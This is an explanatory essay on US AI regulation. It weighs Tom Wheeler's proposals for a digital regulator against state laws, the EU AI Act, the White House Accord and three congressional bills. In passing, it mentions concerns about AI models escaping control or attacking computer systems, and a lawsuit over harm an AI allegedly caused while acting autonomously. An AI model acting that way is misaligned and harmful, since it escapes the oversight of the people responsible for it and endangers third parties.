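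Observers had doubted the agency's prospects from the start. In 2021 the Columbia Journalism Review called creating a new government body in a divided Congress "a long shot." Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Welch and the Republican Marsha Blackburn had started a working group on the subject in 2013. Wheeler deserves very little credit for foresight, even if one reads his complaints as a forecast.

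### State laws and the fight over preemption

In April 2022, Wheeler wrote for Brookings that until Congress set a uniform federal policy, companies would face "unknown decisions from multiple regulators" in the states and abroad, which could split a single digital market into smaller and less efficient pieces. Axios' *Ex-FCC chief* (2018) had already reported him urging technology companies to work with federal policymakers or face messier rules from states and foreign regulators.

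The states acted, as Wheeler expected. By his count, state legislatures were considering about 1,200 AI bills by early 2026. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but later postponed its start date. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) describes as the country's first law to require independent safety audits.

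Federal policymakers responded by trying to remove the state rules before writing any of their own. After the Senate rejected such a provision 99–1 in July 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar one to the annual defense bill and failed again. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but Congress can, and on March 20, 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so in the legislative framework that Wheeler and Baer attacked. Congress had not done so by early December, and none of the three major frontier AI bills then before it would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

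Wheeler's warning was right, though fairly safe by 2022 because California and the EU already had their own privacy laws. The pattern did extend to new subjects, as he predicted. The damage has been smaller than he feared, at least for the most advanced models. New York's governor had her state's bill rewritten to follow California's closely, so a developer can meet much of both laws with the same paperwork.

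Wheeler misjudged how companies would react to the prospect of 50 sets of rules. He thought it would make a federal regulator attractive to them, and called supporting one "an act of enlightened self-interest." Many companies instead asked Congress to override the states without creating a regulator.

### Whether Europe set the terms

Wheeler argued that, just as the first company into a market gains an advantage, the first government to regulate "defines the discussion from that point forward for all nations." His model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. American companies with European customers had to obey it, and many found it simpler to run one system everywhere. California and China then borrowed from it, although China made an exception for government surveillance.

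In March 2023 Wheeler applied this rule to the United States. He said "the odds are high" that when Congress did act on the platforms, it would have to follow standards already set in Europe and Britain. Congress has not acted, so that forecast remains open, but the rule can be tested, first on the platforms and then on AI.

The EU's Digital Markets Act made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones from March 2024. Apple did so in the EU but kept its old system in the United States. Wheeler had written in 2022 that splitting the internet this way was technically possible but costly. Apple evidently found the cost bearable, since software can tell where a customer lives and the company had billions of dollars in fees to protect. The European approach did spread through legislation, as Japan passed a similar law and Apple opened iPhones to rival stores there in December 2025.

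The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and applies stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. Wheeler expected other countries to copy it, and *AI Regulation is Coming*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, also predicted that they probably would. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares some of the Act's structure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, and California's requirement to publish safety plans resembles part of that code.

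But the EU has since retreated. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk uses, due that August, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reported that one speaker at a June 2026 conference thought the Act was unlikely to set the world's rules as its drafters had hoped. Another joked that the idea was "Brussels fan fiction" and called the GDPR's compliance costs a warning to other countries. The Trump administration treated European technology rules as an attack on American companies that it should resist, rather than as a model.

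Going first also has a disadvantage that Wheeler's comparison with business leaves out. What he calls the Red Queen problem, the difficulty of keeping up with AI, is worst for whoever writes the rules first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through negotiations.

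His first-mover claim was partly right. European law has shaped what American AI companies do in Europe and has influenced some legislators elsewhere, but it has not set the terms for everyone. Wheeler still admires the European approach. He told Hannah McCarthy of the Irish news site The Currency in an interview that the United States has "a lot to learn from the EU" (*Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, 2026).

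### The companies change their minds, twice

In 2022 Wheeler thought corporate support might break the deadlock. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had backed a federal regulator, and so had Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who told Welch at a congressional hearing in March 2021 (Wheeler misdates it to March 2019) that it "could be very effective." The heads of Google and Twitter had declined to answer the same question. Wheeler called the backing of two of the five largest platform companies "a huge step forward."

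By June 2023 Wheeler was warier. He noted that nine days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. "The details really matter," Altman explained. Wheeler also suspected that established companies liked licensing because it would keep newcomers out.

The suspicion was sound. Within two years, much of the industry's support for regulation had gone. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May, Altman told another Senate hearing that making companies get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous." That summer, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's SB 53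 and later gave $20 million to a group supporting regulation.

The mood had changed again by September 2026. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry was warning urgently about AI's dangers while the president and Congress held back. The voluntary White House Accord followed two weeks later. Wheeler's "huge step forward" was therefore wrong if he meant that corporate endorsements would bring a regulator closer. Companies risked nothing by endorsing the idea as long as no bill was near passing, and they could withdraw their support just as easily.

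### Whether Congress will act now

In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (July 2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, called it a "near certainty" that Congress would regulate AI labs, probably in the term that begins in January 2027. He expects the companies' own interests to lead to a law. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are investing too much to live with improvised government decisions, and that they want federal help to stop Chinese firms from copying their work. They also need land and power for data centers, which are so unpopular with voters that some officials have called for moratoriums. Hundt proposed a federal auction to match developers with willing communities, which would get cheap clean power in return.

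Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by that autumn, though McDaniel (2026) cautioned in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that legislation might not come quickly. Hundt's forecast is bolder than Wheeler's because it gives a likely period, and if Congress reaches the end of its term in January 2029 without an AI law, that would be strong evidence against it. Some of his reasons already applied in 2023, when the labs also said they wanted clear federal rules and Congress passed none. The fight over data centers is newer, and it involves something the companies badly need from government while voters are pressing their representatives about the same issue.

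## The proposed digital agency and what Washington set up instead

Congress could base an AI regulator on the Digital Platform Agency that Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) proposed in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* Phil Verveer, an antitrust lawyer, had advised Wheeler at the FCC, and Gene Kimmelman was a consumer advocate who had worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division. They were thinking mainly of the dominant search, shopping and social media companies. They discussed AI as something that would entrench those companies, because more data improves the AI, which improves the products, which bring in more data.

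### Two old duties

The agency would apply two principles from the common law, the law judges have built up case by case. Under the duty of care, a company must look for the harm its product could do and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the duty to deal, a company that controls something essential to others must let them use it on fair terms. English judges long ago imposed this duty on innkeepers and ferry operators.

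Modern antitrust law has kept little of the duty to deal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no obligation to help its rivals, so Congress would have to revive the duty by statute. Courts still enforce the duty of care in ordinary negligence suits, but those come after an injury, and the agency could act earlier.

Wheeler and colleagues wanted "risk management rather than micromanagement," and they ruled out treating platforms like utilities. They suggested the agency might address platforms that do not work with competing services or that favor their own products, as well as the handling of personal data. Companies would help write the detailed rules, called codes of conduct. The agency would keep an independent right to bring cases, partly to discourage companies from stalling the drafting, since it could act without them.

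### How the agency would write a code

Wheeler adapted the plan to AI in his June 2023 Brookings article on the three challenges. His model was the mobile phone standard, which engineers from competing companies have revised from 1G to 5G as the technology changed. Such standards cover whether devices work together, and he wanted a similar process for how companies behave, with the six steps below. The voice-cloning details are added as an illustration and are not Wheeler's.

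1. The agency names a problem and sets a timetable. Here, some services will clone a voice from a few seconds of audio without checking that the speaker agreed, and the agency allows nine months to deal with it.
2. The agency publishes its own analysis, with possible remedies. Wheeler calls this the "prosecutor's brief." Staff count complaints, try to clone voices on the ten largest services, and report how many let them.
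3. Experts from industry, civil society and government draft a code. They agree that a service must have the speaker read a random sentence aloud before it clones a voice. The companies win an exemption for business customers.
4. The group submits its draft by the deadline, and the agency approves or edits it line by line. The agency strikes out the exemption.
5. The agency enforces the approved code. A service that skips the check pays a fine, even if no victim has come forward.
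6. An advisory group from industry, universities and civil society tracks the results and looks for new problems. It finds that scammers have switched to free software that runs on a laptop, and the process begins again.

Existing law covers the scams themselves. The code in this example would also reach the company that makes the tool, as the FTC briefly did with Rytr. But the code would do little about the free software, because there may be no company behind it to fine. Wheeler and Levin acknowledged in 2024 that open models, which anyone with the skills can change, make safety harder.

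Europe has since tried a similar process. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models with input from about a thousand participants. They started in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, which was two months late but still fast for a regulator. However, signing was voluntary, and Meta refused.

Wheeler's proposal also had American precedents. FINRA, an industry body, writes rules for stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. NERC writes reliability standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, and its standards were originally voluntary. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards mandatory. This history supports Wheeler's argument better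 than his own account, which said that Congress created NERC after blackouts.

In his December 2025 slides, Wheeler still proposed applying the "technical standards model" to behavior, with the government overseeing the process and approving the result.

### Why he rejected licensing

Wheeler agreed with Altman about the need for an agency but not about licenses. In June 2023, he wrote for Brookings that a federal license can be like a moat around a castle, because newcomers must win permission to compete in a forum where big companies can use their political influence. Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, called licensing "impractical and anti-competitive." He agreed with its supporters that AI needs technical and behavioral standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. In 2023 he had also been open to "some form of licensing," as long as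 nobody treated it as a complete solution.

Wheeler's argument works well for office software and most chatbots, where a regulator can correct a mistake later. It is weaker for a model that can break into computer networks, because a fine comes after the damage and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A license that applied only to the few most powerful models would also keep out fewer newcomers than he feared, because building one already costs so much. Large companies would have an advantage in his own process too, because they can afford to send experts to every drafting group.

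### Capture

A regulator can end up serving the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. For example, in 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal.

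Wheeler's writing implies the reply that, without a regulator, the industry is already in charge. In 2020 he and his coauthors described the dominant platforms as "governments unto themselves," and in 2023 he warned against letting AI companies become "pseudo-governments." On that view, even a weak agency might look like an improvement.

Companies that help draft an official code might use it to constrain their competitors, who aren't bound by the rules a company writes for itself. Wheeler's design has some protection against this, since the agency would publish its own analysis before the companies start drafting, civil society would take part, and the agency could edit the result. His record is also mildly reassuring, since he imposed net neutrality on the industries he had once lobbied for.

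### A president who can fire the regulator

In February 2026 Wheeler was still calling for an "independent expert agency." Since 1935, the Supreme Court had let Congress protect members of bodies such as the FTC from dismissal unless they neglected their duties or misbehaved. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging either, and she sued. The Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that, as a result, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

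This is a bigger problem for Wheeler's plan than the capture objection. His agency chooses which problems to address and makes the final decision on each code, so a president could block a code at the start, weaken it at the end, or have the agency enforce it against only some companies. The Court had given some warning in June 2020, two months before the Digital Platform Agency paper came out, when it ruled in *Seila Law* that the president could fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

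Wheeler could no longer promise that the agency would be independent of the White House, but part of his design would survive. Outside experts would still draft each code, so a president who wanted to severely weaken one would have to overrule them, and companies or consumer groups could challenge an arbitrary change in court.

Gadinis concludes that AI oversight should rely less on a regulator. AI companies already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models, he argues, but nobody independent checks that they did what they said. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify compliance, modeled on international accounting. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in London in 1973, and he describes it as a club for its first quarter century. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it became an independent board with full-time members who had given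 up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

Accounting depends on government more than this history suggests. American companies follow the standards of a similar US board because the SEC requires it. Enron collapsed in 2001 even though an auditor had approved its books, and Congress then created a body under the SEC to inspect auditors. A president who controls the SEC has influence over both bodies. Gadinis's plan would make it harder for a president to rewrite AI safety standards, which is an advantage over Wheeler's, but the government would still have to make the labs follow them.

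Congress could combine the two plans by letting the agency accept or reject a code but not edit it. FERC has this arrangement with NERC: it can send NERC's standards back but can't rewrite them. Giving the agency no role would be legally riskier. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run an FCC subsidy program because the FCC kept final authority.

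### The White House Accord

The pressure for new rules in 2026 came mostly from safety and security incidents. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the latest push began with a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs in a class-action suit argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its AI acted autonomously. On September 16, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Senate leaders that, after the summer's incidents, safety standards must be mandatory and set by "the government, not AI companies."

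Thirteen days later the White House chose a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord with President Trump. He called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." The companies promised internal safety teams, technical controls, outside audits, and reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the text left open the possibility of later regulation.

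The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. In early December, the companies agreed with the task force to form their safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold its board review. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

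In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected in October that the companies could still decide how far their own oversight would go. The December dates did not fix this. A company still writes its own minimum standards and then hires the auditor, so a clean audit means little if the standards are lax.

Londono (2026) was more positive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy organization. He saw the Accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step," although it left questions unanswered. Voluntary commitments have practical advantages. The deadline for hiring auditors is 93 days after the signing, far less time than the FTC needs to write a rule. The companies also know their models better than any official does, and courts won't strike down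 a voluntary commitment for exceeding an agency's statutory authority.

Earlier promises have a less encouraging record. In July 2023, AI companies made commitments to the Biden White House that included internal and external testing for cybersecurity dangers. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. In *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, Wheeler (2023) counted the pledges among his reasons for optimism and noted that the FTC would enforce them. Three years later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security in the months before the Hugging Face breach.

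The FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception. But Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. The Accord also covers only its signatories, which don't include Microsoft or Amazon. Wheeler and Levin had asked for standards that apply to everyone, to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies profit by cutting corners.

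### A FINRA for AI, and three bills

The Treasury Department has proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI that would report to a Treasury official, which is closer to Wheeler's 2023 plan. Gadinis calls it a "FINRA for AI" and rejects it because the president could fire that official. Wheeler cited FINRA to show that government can supervise rules written by others, but he would probably object to this version because he wanted civil society and government experts to draft the rules alongside industry. Brokers obey FINRA because federal law requires nearly all of them to join. An AI version would need a similar law, or it would depend on voluntary membership.

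Three proposals in Congress go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. The revised bill, led by Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.

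Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that Wheeler opposed, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a June 2026 executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to models up to thirty days before release. Gadinis reports that Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July only after the federal government approved it. A license with published criteria might be fairer to newcomers than that arrangement, because they could at least find out what was required of them.

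The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who approves | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler's digital agency | Experts from industry, civil society and government | The agency, which can edit | The agency |
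| White House Accord | Each company | Each company, with a review by its board committee | Nobody, under the Accord itself |
| FINRA for AI | An industry body, if it follows FINRA's model | A government supervisor | The industry body, if Congress gives it the power |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers write their own safety plans | No binding federal safety standards to approve | The Commerce regulator can block a dangerous model |
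| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator | The regulator, before each release | The regulator, by refusing or blocking a model |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce regulator | The regulator, with evaluators inside companies | The regulator, and courts through liability |

None of the three bills focuses on the problems that led Wheeler to propose an agency. His initial concern was platforms that misuse personal data and shut out competitors, and the duty to deal was half of his legal basis. The bills' sponsors are mainly worried about models that escape control or attack computer systems. A regulator could evaluate frontier models well and still leave a few companies in control of cloud computing, since a concentrated market can produce a safe model. Wheeler's original agency could have opened the platforms to competitors without employing anyone who knew how to test an AI agent.

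### Whether the innovators made the rules

In June 2023 Wheeler wrote for Brookings that innovators had made the rules of the digital age, largely because the government had not, and that AI companies would do the same if the government let them. He was *right* about the safety of the most advanced models. There was almost no federal law on the subject, and the companies filled the gap with their own safety frameworks, release decisions and, under the Accord, minimum standards. The prediction was not very risky, because he was extending a pattern he had already seen on social media. It also has limits, since the federal government controls chip exports and has gained a say over some releases, and California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. But the companies still write most of what goes into those plans.

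AI companies have also tried to write the federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

Wheeler added that rules written by industry would naturally benefit the companies that write them. He is only partly right. The draft bill fits his description, if Hashim reads it correctly. Anthropic's decision in April to hold back its most capable model fits less well, because the company gave up months of general sales.
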